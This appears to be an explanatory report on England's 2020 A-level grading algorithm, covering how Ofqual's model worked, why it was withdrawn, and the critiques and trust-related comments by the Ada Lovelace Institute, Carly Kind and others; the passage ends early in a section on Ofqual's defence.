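# Carly Kind and the Ada Lovelace Institute on the 2020 A-level grading algorithm

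## How the 2020 A-level grades were calculated and withdrawn

Carly Kind, a human rights lawyer, was director from 2019 to 2024 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. In August 2020, Kind and the Institute both commented on England's attempt to grade a whole year of school-leavers with a statistical model. Their comments matter because the case was an early and very public test of the Institute's central concern, which is how far a public body may let an algorithm decide something important about a person and what the body then owes that person.

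A-levels are subject exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 18, usually three at a time. Grades run from A* to E, with U for ungraded, and most university offers depend on them. In England, four exam boards set and mark the papers, and a regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards. Ofqual's job includes guarding against grade inflation, which is a rise in grades that does not reflect a rise in attainment.

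### The direction and the data

On 18 March 2020, as Covid-19 closed schools, the government cancelled that summer's exams. On 31 March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, sent a formal direction to Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier. In the *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), Williamson asked for results based on schools' judgements of their own students. He also directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal only if the process had used the wrong data or been run incorrectly, and anyone unhappy with a grade could sit an exam later.

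Both aims could be met only if teachers across the country predicted about as many top grades as earlier students had earned. Ofqual did not expect this. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the interim report that sets out the model, cites past research in which teachers' predictions were too high for roughly a third of grades, correct for half and too low for a sixth. The same research found teachers much better at ranking students, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between their estimates and the grades students went on to get.

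Ofqual asked schools and colleges to give every student a teacher-assessed grade in each subject, and to rank their students in that subject from strongest to weakest. The grade, officially called a "centre assessment grade", was the one the school judged the student would most likely have got in the exam. Schools had to keep both the grades and the rankings from students and parents, to protect teachers from pressure.

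The teacher-assessed grades would have raised the share of A* grades in England from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed afterwards had graded their students as they would perform on a good day, though every year some students have a bad one. Ofqual addressed this through standardisation, which means adjusting grades so that they represent the same standard across schools and years. Another reason for the adjustment was that some schools had graded more generously than others, which would have put students at the more cautious schools at a disadvantage.

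### From a school's past results to a student's grade

Ofqual tested several models on earlier years' data and chose the Direct Centre Performance model ("centre" means a school or college in the exam system), partly because it predicted 2019 grades best.

The exam boards first pooled each school's results in the subject for 2017, 2018 and 2019 and worked out what share of those students had reached each grade or better.

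They then adjusted that record for the strength of this year's class, using results in GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16. Nationally, the boards sorted past students into ten equal bands by average GCSE score and counted the A-level grades that each band went on to get. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, against 0.5% of the fifth band. The boards used that table to estimate how the school's past students and this year's class would each do if they matched the national pattern. They then adjusted the school's record by the difference between the two estimates. A school that regularly beat the national pattern kept its advantage, because its past results already reflected it.

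In simple form, for any one grade at any one school:

**P = c + r × (q − p)**

- *P* is the predicted share of this year's class at that grade or higher.
- *c* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or higher.
- *q* is the share of this year's class who would get it if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results.
- *p* is the same estimate for the school's past students.
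- *r* is the match rate, the proportion of students whose GCSE records the boards could find. They took the lower of two figures, one for this year's class and one for past students.

Ofqual writes this as a weighted average of *c* and *c + q − p*, with weights of *1 − r* and *r*, which simplifies to the line above. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past students had got a B or better, *q* was 43.7%, *p* was 38.3% and *r* was 0.89, which gives a prediction of 47.5%. If the boards could not match any students, *r* was zero and the class was given the school's past distribution.

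Next the boards gave out the predicted number of each grade in rank order, starting with the top-ranked students and the highest grade. They did not use the teacher-assessed grades in this step, and a student's own GCSE results counted only as part of the average strength of the class.

In the last stage, the boards produced the calculated grades. They converted each student's position into a notional mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and set national grade boundaries so that each subject's totals were close to a national prediction. Students near a boundary could move up or down at this point.

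Suppose a school entered 75 students for chemistry over the past three years, and none got an A* and three got an A. This year it has 25 students, with somewhat better GCSE results than the earlier students. The exam boards can match 20 of the 25 to their GCSE results, so *r* is 0.8.

| Grade or higher | Past share (*c*) | Adjustment (*q − p*) | Predicted share (*P*) | Students out of 25 | Ranks given this grade |
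|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1 | 0.8% | 0 | none |
| A | 4% | +3 | 6.4% | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 20% | +5 | 24.0% | 6 | 3–6 |
| C | 52% | +5 | 56.0% | 14 | 7–14 |
| D | 80% | +4 | 83.2% | 21 | 15–21 |
| E | 94.7% | +2 | 96.3% | 24 | 22–24 |
| U | 100% | 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |

The teacher is sure that the student at the top of the list would have got an A*. The class is predicted to get a fifth of one A*, which rounds to none, so the student gets an A. This student has about 579 notional marks on Ofqual's scale. An A* nominally starts at 600, so the student would get one only if the national boundary were about 21 marks lower. The third student gets a B, although the teacher expected an A. The student at the bottom of the list gets a U, even if the teacher thought that everyone would pass.

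Nothing the top student had done could change this. Better GCSEs would have raised the prediction for the whole class only slightly, because they were one record among 20. The school could not help either, since it had already ranked the student first and the rank order did not record how far ahead the student was.

### The exception for small classes

Where a school had few entries in a subject, its past results were a poor guide, and Ofqual thought it indefensible to standardise on them. For those classes it fell back on the teachers' grades. The test was not the size of this year's class alone. Ofqual used the harmonic mean of this year's entries and the total entries in the historical data, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

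**H = 2 ÷ (1/entries this year + 1/past entries)**

Where *H* was below 5, students received their teacher-assessed grades, as they did at schools with no past entries in the subject. Above 15, the formula alone determined how many of each grade the class got. In between, the boards blended the teachers' grade distribution with the formula's, giving the teachers' a weight of (15 − *H*) ÷ 10, so that each counted for half at an *H* of 10. The chemistry class above has an *H* of 37.5, so the formula alone applies. A school with ten entries every year has an *H* of exactly 15, so the common shorthand "classes under 15" makes the exception sound wider than it was.

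Teachers' grades tended to be high, so the exception for small classes was bound to raise results. Ofqual considered offsetting this by marking down students in larger classes, but decided against it because generous grading in small classes would then have lowered their grades. They were still at a disadvantage compared with students in small classes.

How much a student gained depended heavily on the subject. In Latin, 72.4% of schools fell below the lower threshold and 2.6% were fully subject to the formula, compared with 9.1% and 70.9% in maths. Among students with GCSE records, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction in Latin and 0.4 points higher in maths.

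Private schools had more of these small classes than most schools and colleges. Ofqual reported in its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (December 2020) that about 8% of private-school entries were in classes that kept their teachers' grades outright, compared with 5% at comprehensives and under 1% at sixth-form colleges, which teach large numbers of 16- to 19-year-olds. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 5.4 percentage points at private schools, 2.7 at comprehensives and 0.2 at sixth-form colleges.

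Ofqual attributes the uneven rises mainly to small classes, which is probably right, but full exemption cannot explain all of the difference. Without the fully exempt classes, about 47.7% of private schools' grades were still A or above, compared with 43.3% for all their classes in 2019. The blended middle band presumably accounts for a good part of the rest, and a stronger year group may have contributed. Free schools, which are state-funded, also had many tiny classes, with a proportion of about 17%. No part of the formula referred to a school's type or fees. The advantage came from a reasonable statistical precaution for small classes, which are common in private schools.

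### Five days in August

Students got their calculated grades on Thursday 13 August. That morning JCQ, the exam boards' joint body, announced in *UK standards have been maintained and top grades A\*-A rise* (2020) that the share of A\* and A grades had risen by 2.4 percentage points across the UK. By the measure in Williamson's direction, the model had succeeded, and if anything its grades were too generous.

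Students compared their calculated grades with their teachers' judgments. In England, 39.1% of calculated grades were lower than the teacher had judged, about 280,000 in all. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.3% of all grades were two lower and 0.2% were three or more lower. Only 2.2% were higher. Because most students take several subjects, the share of students affected was larger than the share of grades. Ofqual's later count implies that about two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered.

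Scotland's government had already dropped a similar adjustment on 11 August, after a week of complaints. Williamson ruled out doing the same on 15 August, while students protested and lawyers prepared challenges. On 17 August the government and Ofqual reversed course and let students receive the teacher-assessed grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one. AQA's *Summer results* (2020), a notice from one of the exam boards that day, confirmed that the rule would also cover the GCSE results due later that week. Collier resigned on 25 August.

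New national totals came out on 20 August. The A* share had risen from 8.9% under the model to 14.3%, Whieldon reported in *Top results at A-level almost double under new system* (2020).

| A-level grades in England | A* | A or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7% | 25.2% | 75.5% |
| 2020, model (13 August) | 8.9% | 27.6% | 78.0% |
| 2020, teacher-assessed grades alone | 13.9% | 37.7% | 87.0% |
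| 2020, final rule (higher of the two) | 14.3% | 38.1% | 87.5% |

The final grades were slightly higher overall than even the teachers' grades, because students kept the model's grade where it was higher than the teacher's. This happened in 15,939 cases. The remaining grades, nearly 98% of the total, were the ones teachers had submitted in June. The number of students with three A-levels, all at A*, was 7,754, compared with 2,996 under the model and 3,007 in 2019.

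## The Institute's analysis of 18 August 2020

The day after the government abandoned the calculated grades, the Institute published a long blog post about what had gone wrong. In *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, Elliot Jones and Cansu Safak (2020) begin by conceding several points to Ofqual. With schools closed and exams cancelled, there were no good options, and standardising teachers' grades with an algorithm could have worked in principle. The model was neither advanced nor new. Ofqual had also consulted the public in April and confirmed in June that it would standardise grades statistically.

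They argue that Ofqual needed to exceed existing standards of openness and accountability because the public was already sceptical of algorithms and had little trust in the government's use of data. They criticise Ofqual's approach in six areas: the choice of goal, accuracy, outside scrutiny, equality, data protection law and redress (a way for a person to have a wrong decision corrected and its consequences reversed).

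### The choice of goal

Anyone who builds an algorithm has to decide what to prioritise when it cannot get everything right. Jones and Safak call this "a political question, not just a technical one". Ofqual put steady national results and plausible results for each school ahead of accuracy for individual students. Jones and Safak argue that this choice did the most harm to strong students at schools with weak records, such as an A* student hoping to be the first from their school to go to Oxford or Cambridge.

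The Institute's analysis does not put all the blame on Ofqual. Jo-Anne Baird, a member of Ofqual's Standing Advisory Group, had said publicly that Ofqual was under specific instructions to control grade inflation, and that the algorithm was the best anyone could get within those limits.

Jones and Safak then ask why the public had to wait until results day to learn the goal. This overstates the delay, because their footnote for the goal cites an Ofqual blog post from 24 July, almost three weeks earlier. Ofqual did withhold the exact model until 13 August, and without it nobody outside Ofqual could work out how the goal would affect a particular student.

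Ofqual seems to have had two reasons for waiting. Jones and Safak presume it worried that teachers might tailor their grades to the formula, but that risk ended once schools had submitted everything in June. Ofqual also held that all students should get their results at the same time. This reason has some force, since a school that knew the formula could have used its past results, GCSE data and rank order to estimate most of its students' grades. But Parliament's education committee urged Ofqual in July to be fully open about the model, and Jones and Safak think public scrutiny mattered more than a simultaneous announcement.

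Earlier publication alone would not have satisfied Jones and Safak. They cite the Institute's report *Confidence in a crisis?* for the view that early openness builds trust, but they call transparency only the start. Ofqual did tell students that an algorithm had decided their grades, and this did not make the grades seem fair. People who learn of a decision afterwards can object, but they have had no part in it. Jones and Safak therefore want the public to debate the goal of a public algorithm democratically before anyone uses the algorithm, as with any other policy.

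That debate would have been worth having only if someone had spelled out the trade-off. Huy Duong, the parent of an A-level student, described how to do this in a comment under Dennis Sherwood's *CAGs rule OK* (2020), an article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Duong thought Ofqual should have told Williamson how much injustice to individuals would come with a given limit on grade inflation, and left the minister to decide.

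It is harder to say what the public would have chosen in April. Jones and Safak take the August reaction as clear evidence that people did not want a system with this goal, but people were reacting to losses particular students had already suffered. In April, they would have had to weigh the risk of such losses against a large rise in grades, which might have seemed unfair to students in other years.

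### How accurate the model was

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it reproduced about 60% of A-level grades on average. Jones and Safak first call this unacceptably low, then largely withdraw the criticism because an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's at a similar rate. They conclude that for most students the model was "no less variable" than an exam.

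The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Ofqual had no teachers' rank orders for 2019 and so ranked students by their exam marks when it tested the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*, George Constantinides, a professor of digital computation at Imperial College London, said that this overstated the model's accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that the model correctly predicts two As and three Bs for a class of five. If Ofqual ranks the students by their exam marks, all five get the correct grade. If a teacher ranks them instead and puts the second-best student third, two of the five grades are wrong, even though the prediction for the class is still correct. In 2020 the model depended on teachers' rankings, which are good but far from perfect.

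Tom Fincham Haines, of the University of Bath, went further in the same collection, saying that Ofqual had let the algorithm "cheat" and had then chosen whichever model was best at cheating. The second charge is less well supported. If the 11 models Ofqual compared all used the same ranking, they all had the same advantage, and the test could still have shown which one best predicted each class's results.

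Sherwood objects to the benchmark. Using research that Ofqual published in 2018, Sherwood calculates that about one exam grade in four is wrong, meaning that a senior examiner's marking would have led to a different grade. Exam grades are therefore about 75% reliable on average, noticeably better than 60%, but reliability varies widely between subjects. Exam grades are about 96% reliable in maths, where the model matched only 61% of them, and 56% reliable in history, where it matched 68%. Jones and Safak's phrase "broadly comparable" may therefore be fair for some subjects, but it is badly wrong for maths, where most schools were fully subject to the formula.

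In the figures for history, the model appears to predict exam grades more accurately than examiners can award them, probably because the two percentages measure different things. If an examiner marked a student too generously in 2019, the rank that Ofqual took from that mark was also too high. The model would then tend to repeat the examiner's error, which would count as a correct prediction in the test.

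Nobody can find out how accurate the calculated grades of 2020 were, because the students sat no exam to compare them with. Sherwood makes this point against the model, but it applies equally to the teachers' grades. Sherwood calls those grades the fairest ever but admits to having no robust numbers. In earlier research that Ofqual cited, teachers' predictions matched exam results only about half the time, which gives some reason to doubt the teachers' grades. Even if the model's true accuracy was somewhat below 60%, it may have done no worse than teachers by that measure.

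Jones and Safak suspect there was too little good data to build an acceptable model that put individual accuracy first. Sherwood thinks the attempt to predict every school's grades was bound to fail, and would have used a much simpler model, and only to check whether the grades each school submitted were plausible given its history. That would have left more of the decision with people who knew the students, but made the national result less predictable.

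### Outside experts and the equality assessment

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, was concerned that Ofqual's technical advisory group consisted mainly of government employees and current or former employees of the exam regulators. It offered some of its fellows as independent experts. Jones and Safak report that Ofqual made a strict five-year non-disclosure agreement a condition of their involvement. After the grades were withdrawn, Ofqual defended the agreement, according to Research Professional News, while the director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called for a "swift postmortem".

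Ofqual could easily have justified a few months of secrecy, because it did not want schools to know the formula before they submitted their grades. That reason does not explain a five-year term, which would have kept the experts quiet until after the students had left university.

Outsiders found problems quickly once they could see the model, which is the best evidence that they would have helped earlier. Constantinides published a critique on 15 August, two days after Ofqual released the details. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Constantinides also criticised the adjustment for students' earlier results, which was likely to penalise schools that are good at helping weaker students catch up. Another objection was that Ofqual gave each student a single grade without indicating how uncertain it was. Independent statisticians could have raised all of this in May or June. They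 could not have changed the instruction to hold grades down, but they might have made its harm harder to ignore.

Ofqual had carried out an equality impact assessment for each of its consultations. Some respondents thought the research behind the assessments was out of date. A former director of education objected that it overlooked teachers' under-prediction of Black students' grades, and that some students would suffer two or three times over from low expectations and discrimination. Jones and Safak welcome Ofqual's stated concern for fairness but do not think it has shown how the model dealt with these objections. They want public bodies to publish full impact assessments before using a system.

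Much of this criticism is about teachers. In larger classes, a teacher's bias could affect a student's calculated grade only through the rank order. After the government reversed its decision and replaced the calculated grades with teachers' own, the same bias could affect the result directly. The reversal did not address this objection and may have made the problem worse for some students.

### Whether the grades broke data protection law

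Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that still applied in Britain in 2020, an organisation generally may not make a significant decision about a person solely by automated means. The legal scholar Malgorzata Cyndecka lists the exceptions in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises it. Even then, the organisation has to provide safeguards, such as letting the person contest the outcome and have a human intervene.

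Ofqual maintained that Article 22 did not apply, because it was profiling schools rather than individuals and because people reviewed the results. Jones and Safak write that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, accepted this interpretation. But in the statement quoted at length in *Exam results put reliance on algorithms in the spotlight*, an article from the law firm news service Out-Law, the ICO reported Ofqual's position without endorsing it. The ICO added that the law requires organisations to treat personal data fairly even where a decision is not automated. GRC World Forums reported that the ICO was still making enquiries after the government had dropped the grades.

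Reuben Binns, a computer scientist whom Jones and Safak cite, called Ofqual's reading absurd. Teachers supplied the rank order as an input, but the algorithm made the final decision. Reviewing a school's results is also not the same as reviewing an individual student's grade. Cyndecka makes a similar argument about the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school diploma whose organisers had also cancelled exams and used a grading model. That model also used teachers' predictions, but Cyndecka holds that human input to a calculation does not take the result outside Article 22.

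Binns and Cyndecka seem to have the better argument. In the chemistry class described earlier, no step in the model required anyone at the exam board to ask whether the top student deserved an A*. But a ruling against Ofqual might not have cancelled the grades. Ofqual could have tried to rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises, but it would then have had to give students a real way to contest their grades.

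Norway's data protection authority took a different approach to the IB grades, giving notice in early August that it intended to order the IB organisation to correct them. The organisation had based the grades on coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's past record. O'Hare and Amparbeng summarise the authority's reasons in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The authority considered the grades unfair because they depended partly on how other students had done at the same school, and because the organisation had not properly explained how it weighted the three factors. It also considered them inaccurate because a school's record might not reflect what an individual student could do.

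The two regulators were mostly answering different questions, although Jones and Safak present their positions as a divergence over the same law. The ICO's statement dealt largely with automated decisions, while the Norwegian authority relied on the GDPR's general principles of fairness, transparency and accuracy, which apply however much human involvement there is. Those principles probably gave English students a more promising basis for a challenge than Article 22, since Ofqual could not have defended itself by pointing to the teachers and exam board staff who took part. Ofqual's model was also more open to challenge on accuracy than the IB's, because it had no direct measure of a student's work in the subject. The IB model at least included each student's coursework, which external examiners had reviewed.

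The Norwegian finding was only a draft, and it is unclear whether the authority ever made it final. The IB organisation adjusted its results in mid-August and promised that nobody's grade would go down. Its lawyers denied any breach and disputed Norway's jurisdiction, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). They argued that the relevant operations were in the organisation's Cardiff office, which would have made the ICO the lead regulator. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, was acting for IB students in a data protection challenge by December. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) pointed out that the IB organisation had submitted its model to Ofqual before using it. The ICO would therefore have been examining a second grading model that Ofqual had seen in advance.

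### Appeals and lost university places

Williamson's direction had allowed appeals only for errors of data or procedure, and schools had to bring them on students' behalf. On 12 August, the day before results, Williamson announced that students could also appeal using their mock exam results. Mock exams are practice papers that schools set and mark. Ofqual published its criteria for a valid mock on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. When Jones and Safak wrote on 18 August, it was still unclear whether any of these appeals would go ahead.

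Jones and Safak thought that even a stable appeals procedure would have come too late. Universities were already using the calculated grades to accept and reject students, and were filling their places for the year. A student who won an appeal in September might have had the right grade but no university place. Students could instead sit an exam in the autumn or the following summer, but this could mean giving up a year of university or full-time work and paying for more study. Jones and Safak added that such remedies favoured families with the means to pursue them.

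The Institute holds that redress is meaningful only if it can reverse the consequences of the original mistake. It thinks schools should have been able to appeal in the weeks before results day, while a corrected grade could still save a student's university place.

Earlier appeals would have needed wider grounds. The top chemistry student could not have appealed successfully under the original rules at any date, because the exam board had the right data and ran the model as Ofqual intended. The school would have needed a way to show that this student was much stronger than its past students, and Sherwood notes that Ofqual did not let schools explain such outliers when they submitted their grades. The exam boards would also have needed time. If schools had contested even a tenth of the lowered grades, the boards would have had about 28,000 cases to decide in a few weeks.

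The reversal on 17 August left some students with no better remedy. Sherwood believed that some teachers had felt forced to mark down able students because they could not explain an unusual result, and that these students had no right to appeal against the teachers' grades they now received. An anonymous student who commented under Sherwood's article had applied to university with predicted grades of A*AA, but the school submitted BBC and the student lost a place to study biomedical science. The deputy head said that an appeal was impossible without an administrative error or malpractice.

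## Carly Kind's comments in August 2020

Kind wrote about the grading model twice that month. The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit that promotes trustworthy use of data, published the first piece in the week of the government's reversal, as one of five specialists' views on where Ofqual had gone wrong. Kind wrote mostly about trust, saying that the "shambolic unveiling of the A-level results algorithm" had done "immeasurable harm" to confidence in public bodies' use of such systems, and that the images of disadvantaged students protesting against an algorithm "will not fade quickly". Kind then set out four conditions that public bodies should meet to regain that trust.

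Civil Service World ran a shorter version in *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn*. It leaves out the words "shambolic unveiling", which changes the meaning by attributing the harm to the algorithm itself. In the original, Kind blames the way the authorities introduced the algorithm, a narrower complaint that a better process could address.

### Where the four conditions come from

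Kind took the conditions from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020), which came out on 17 August, the day of the reversal. It reports a public deliberation about technologies for leaving lockdown, mainly the NHS contact-tracing app, which would warn people that they had been near someone with Covid-19. In a deliberation, people question experts and discuss the subject with each other before they settle on a view.

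Kind's piece mentions three weeks of deliberation with 30 members of the public. The Institute's report gives the number as 28, which includes only those who stayed to the end. According to *Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (2020), the organisers recruited people through community groups in Kent and in the London borough of Camden, offered them £120 each, and held seven Zoom sessions lasting about nine hours in total. The group was fairly diverse, but it had too few of the youngest and oldest adults, and everyone in it was already online. Kind was one of the experts who spoke to the participants in the first week.

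In Kind's summary, the four conditions are:

- Public bodies should publish clear evidence of whether a technology is effective and accurate, and under what conditions.
- Independent reviewers should have a hand in its development and use.
- People should be able to find out easily what data an organisation will hold, for what purpose and for how long.
- Public bodies should deal in advance with the needs of vulnerable groups and the risks to them, so that benefits do not depend on "a postcode lottery".

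The participants wanted evidence partly because they were frustrated. Before the deliberation, 9 of the 24 people who answered a survey felt poorly informed about the app. Afterwards, 13 of 24 did. The organisers thought the number had probably risen because people had learned enough to ask questions nobody could answer, such as how well the app's trial on the Isle of Wight had gone. The government had not disclosed this.

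### How the grading model measures up

Kind called the conditions "as applicable to public-sector algorithms as they are to public-sector apps", but did not apply them to the grading model one by one. Other contributors to the Open Data Institute's collection provide many of the facts needed to do so.

Ofqual had tested the model's accuracy but did not publish the details until results day, and Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute adds that even then it left out the code. Publishing the average accuracy earlier would have helped only a little, because an average doesn't show how accurate the model was for the students it was likely to grade least accurately, such as a very strong student at a school that had never had one. To address Kind's phrase "under what conditions", Ofqual would have had to show how accuracy varied between subjects, schools and kinds of student while ministers could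 still change course.

The grading model most clearly failed on independent review, because a five-year non-disclosure agreement kept the Royal Statistical Society's experts out. The Institute's report goes further than Kind's summary and calls for an ethics board with the power to stop a launch. A board could more easily use that power against the contact-tracing app, since health officials could still have traced contacts by phone. Blocking the grading model in July would have left about a month to find another way of grading every student in England.

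Ofqual did better at explaining how it used data. In a privacy impact statement, Ofqual (2020) described step by step how the model would combine a school's past results with students' earlier attainment. In the Open Data Institute's collection, Swee Leng Harris of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, objects that this was a simplified substitute for the full data protection impact assessment, which Ofqual did not publish. A full assessment has to cover risks to all of people's rights, not only privacy.

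Still, students were upset that their grades depended on other people's results, and few objected to who held their data or for how long. The Institute's report recommends that people be able to learn which groups an organisation has put them in, reject the classification, challenge a wrong outcome and seek redress. Kind's summary leaves out this recommendation, which fits the students' complaint much better than the points she included. One participant in the deliberation wanted to know "how I'd been pigeonholed", and the grading model classified every student in a large class by school.

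However, a right to reject that classification would have been hard to reconcile with Ofqual's goal. Students who expected their school's record to lower their grades would have opted out, those who expected it to raise them would have stayed in, and national results would have risen.

The condition about vulnerable groups shows how a public body can follow expert advice and still miss the problem. Ofqual compared the model's effects on students of different sexes, ethnic groups and social backgrounds, and Harris accepts that it thought in detail about its equality duties. Tennison points out that this analysis did not detect the advantage to private schools that journalists found when the results came out, and suggests that regulators should also work through scenarios. Harris mentions a student whose teachers predicted a B or C in maths but who got a U, because the student ranked low in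 the class and someone at the school had once got a U. A comparison of group averages can hide such a case, but anyone who had worked through one school's list by hand would probably have noticed it.

### From a voluntary app to compulsory grades

The participants were not asked about exams, so extending their views to algorithms in general was Kind's own judgement. A good argument for it is that people who want evidence and independent review for an app they can refuse to install presumably want at least as much for a decision they cannot refuse.

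But the participants also held "strongly" that the app should not be mandatory, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020). No grading system for a whole year group could have met that demand. A student could avoid a calculated grade only by sitting an exam months later. Participants wanted the four conditions in addition to the freedom to refuse, so they might not have accepted those conditions as enough without that freedom.

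Trust also had a different practical role in the two cases. A contact-tracing app is of little use unless many people install it, so the government needed the public's confidence. The grading model could produce grades without that confidence, and people who distrusted it could stop it only through politics or the courts.

Students also had conflicting interests, because Ofqual was trying to hold the national distribution of grades roughly steady. A higher grade for one student therefore tended to mean a lower one for another. The app mostly lacked this conflict, since warning one person did not prevent it from warning others. Better evidence about accuracy could not have settled who should bear the errors.

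### Whether the affair damaged trust

Kind gave no figures for the harm to trust, and nobody seems to have collected any that could measure it properly. The survey closest to the events is in *The public don't trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them* by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. YouGov questioned 2,076 adults for it between 28 August and 1 September, according to Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*. The survey found that 53% trusted no organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them. Only 7% trusted the education sector to do so, compared with 17% for the NHS.

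BCS published no earlier figures to compare with these, which limits the support they appear to give Kind. Jones and Safak themselves held that the public was already sceptical before August. Social services and the armed forces also scored 7%, though the exam scandal did not involve them. People aged 18 to 24 trusted algorithms in education more (16%) than those over 55 did (5%), although they were closer in age to the students whose grades had been lowered.

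The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which then advised the government, provides a better test in its post *Public trust and transparency* (2020). It had commissioned a poll in late July, before the affair, and repeated it in mid-October. Among people who knew that organisations might use algorithms in decisions about them, the share who objected in principle rose from 19% to 23%. CDEI concluded that this was not "a step change". Roughly 1,200 people answered each time, which gives a margin of error on the difference of a little over three points, so the rise is probably real but small.

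The poll's wording may have hidden some of the damage to trust. In the questionnaire, which is in an appendix to CDEI's *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), respondents said whether they minded a machine supporting a decision about them as long as the decision was fair and accurate. Someone who had stopped believing that public bodies could build a fair and accurate algorithm could still have answered that they did not mind. The poll could also show very little about the people with the most reason to lose trust. It covered only adults, which left out nearly all the GCSE students, and a national sample of about 2,000 would have included only a handful of that year's A-level students.

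There is a small piece of evidence against Kind on how long the images would last. The research firm BritainThinks interviewed members of the public for the government and found almost no awareness that public bodies used algorithms. The exception, reported in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), was "a few participants" who remembered the A-level grades. Most participants apparently did not bring up the case, even though the protests had taken place less than a year earlier.

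By late 2025 it was even harder to trace any effect. That November, Opinium surveyed 2,050 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation foundation. It found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI dangerous and did not want it in the public sector. Education was now one of the more acceptable uses, with 36% in favour, close to the NHS at 38% and ahead of policing at 28%. The 36% does not show a recovery from the 7% of 2020, because BCS asked about algorithms that judge people, whereas a respondent in 2025 could easily have been thinking of a chatbot that helps with homework. Five years of other news about AI and the government also separated the two surveys.

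The damage Kind called "immeasurable" may be impossible to measure. The polls are consistent with a modest loss of trust among adults, and possibly a much larger one among the students, but they do not show the lasting public damage she expected.

### Whether an algorithm should decide at all

Cori Crider, of the legal campaign group Foxglove, disagreed with the emphasis on process in the same collection. Foxglove had backed a student's legal challenge to the grades. Crider called the affair "political, not technical" and criticised campaigners and researchers, Crider included, for spending too much time on how to reduce bias, increase transparency and provide appeals. Such protections can "set a floor of fairness", but they pass over an earlier question. For decisions that affect people's life chances, Crider asks, "are algorithmic systems democratically acceptable at all?" (Civil Service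 World softened this as well, to a question about when they are acceptable.)

The objection does apply to Kind's conditions. If Ofqual had published everything in May, let the Royal Statistical Society's experts review it, released its full data protection assessment and removed the private schools' advantage, the top student in the chemistry class described earlier would still have got an A because of the school's record. A minister could not use Kind's four conditions to decide whether it is acceptable to treat a student this way.

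Crider's position is also incomplete, because whether an algorithm is acceptable depends partly on what would replace it. With the exams cancelled, rejecting the algorithm meant relying on teachers whose generosity varied from school to school. Tennison proposed helping teachers to standardise their predictions together, which would have left less for the algorithm to do, but it isn't obvious that thousands of schools could have managed this by August.

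Process and principle are also less separate than Crider's contrast implies. Crider thinks that if the government had said plainly that it would mark down bright students at struggling schools to limit grade inflation, the reaction might have forced it to change course in time. This argument for openness relies on the public to answer the question of principle once somebody has put it to them honestly. Crider did not think Ofqual's consultation had done so, because only a small circle of experts follows such exercises. The Institute came closer in its deliberation by asking participants under what circumstances a technology like the app would be appropriate, which allowed them to answer "none".

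Kind came closer to addressing Crider's question in an essay for VentureBeat (2020), a technology news site, on 23 August. The essay divides the recent history of AI ethics into three waves. Philosophers dominated the first, which produced 74 sets of principles or guidelines between 2016 and 2019, usually on the assumption that AI would help. Computer scientists led the second and tried to build fairness into models by technical means. Kind objects that these technical fixes let people ask whether a system works but not "whether it should work".

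The third wave, which Kind supports, is about power and justice, and its supporters are more willing to stop a system altogether. Kind's examples include a Dutch court that shut down a fraud-detection system, a British government department that dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications, and the students who protested against their grades.

Ofqual's equality analysis fits Kind's account of the technical approach well. Ofqual looked for differences between groups, but much of the unfairness came from the decision to grade people on their school's record. The protests fit the third wave less well. Many students wanted the grades their teachers had given them, and they got those grades quickly because they and their parents had political influence. Crider makes a similar point about influence, noting that governments had mostly used earlier systems on people who had less of it. The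 students' success does little to help people such as visa applicants.

The essay does not explain how to decide which systems should exist. It endorses litigation, protest, moratoria and bans as well as audits, but Kind describes the Institute's own contribution as developing tools for auditing and assessing algorithms. Crider thought procedural protections of this sort were insufficient.

These two pieces appear to be Kind's only published comments on the case. Kind became Australia's Privacy Commissioner in February 2024, according to AFIA's *Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner, OAIC*, and has since spoken about automated decisions more generally. The law firm Clayton Utz (2025) reported that in May 2025 Kind drew attention to a new Australian rule, due to take effect in late 2026, that will require organisations to state in their privacy policies when they use automated programs for decisions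 that significantly affect people. Ofqual could have met such a rule in 2020 without changing any grades, since it had announced well before results day that it would standardise grades statistically.

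## What later reviews, research and law made of the lessons

### Ofqual's defence

On 2 September 2020, just over two weeks after the reversal, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee that the basic error had been to think the public would ever accept grades awarded in this way (transcript, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020).

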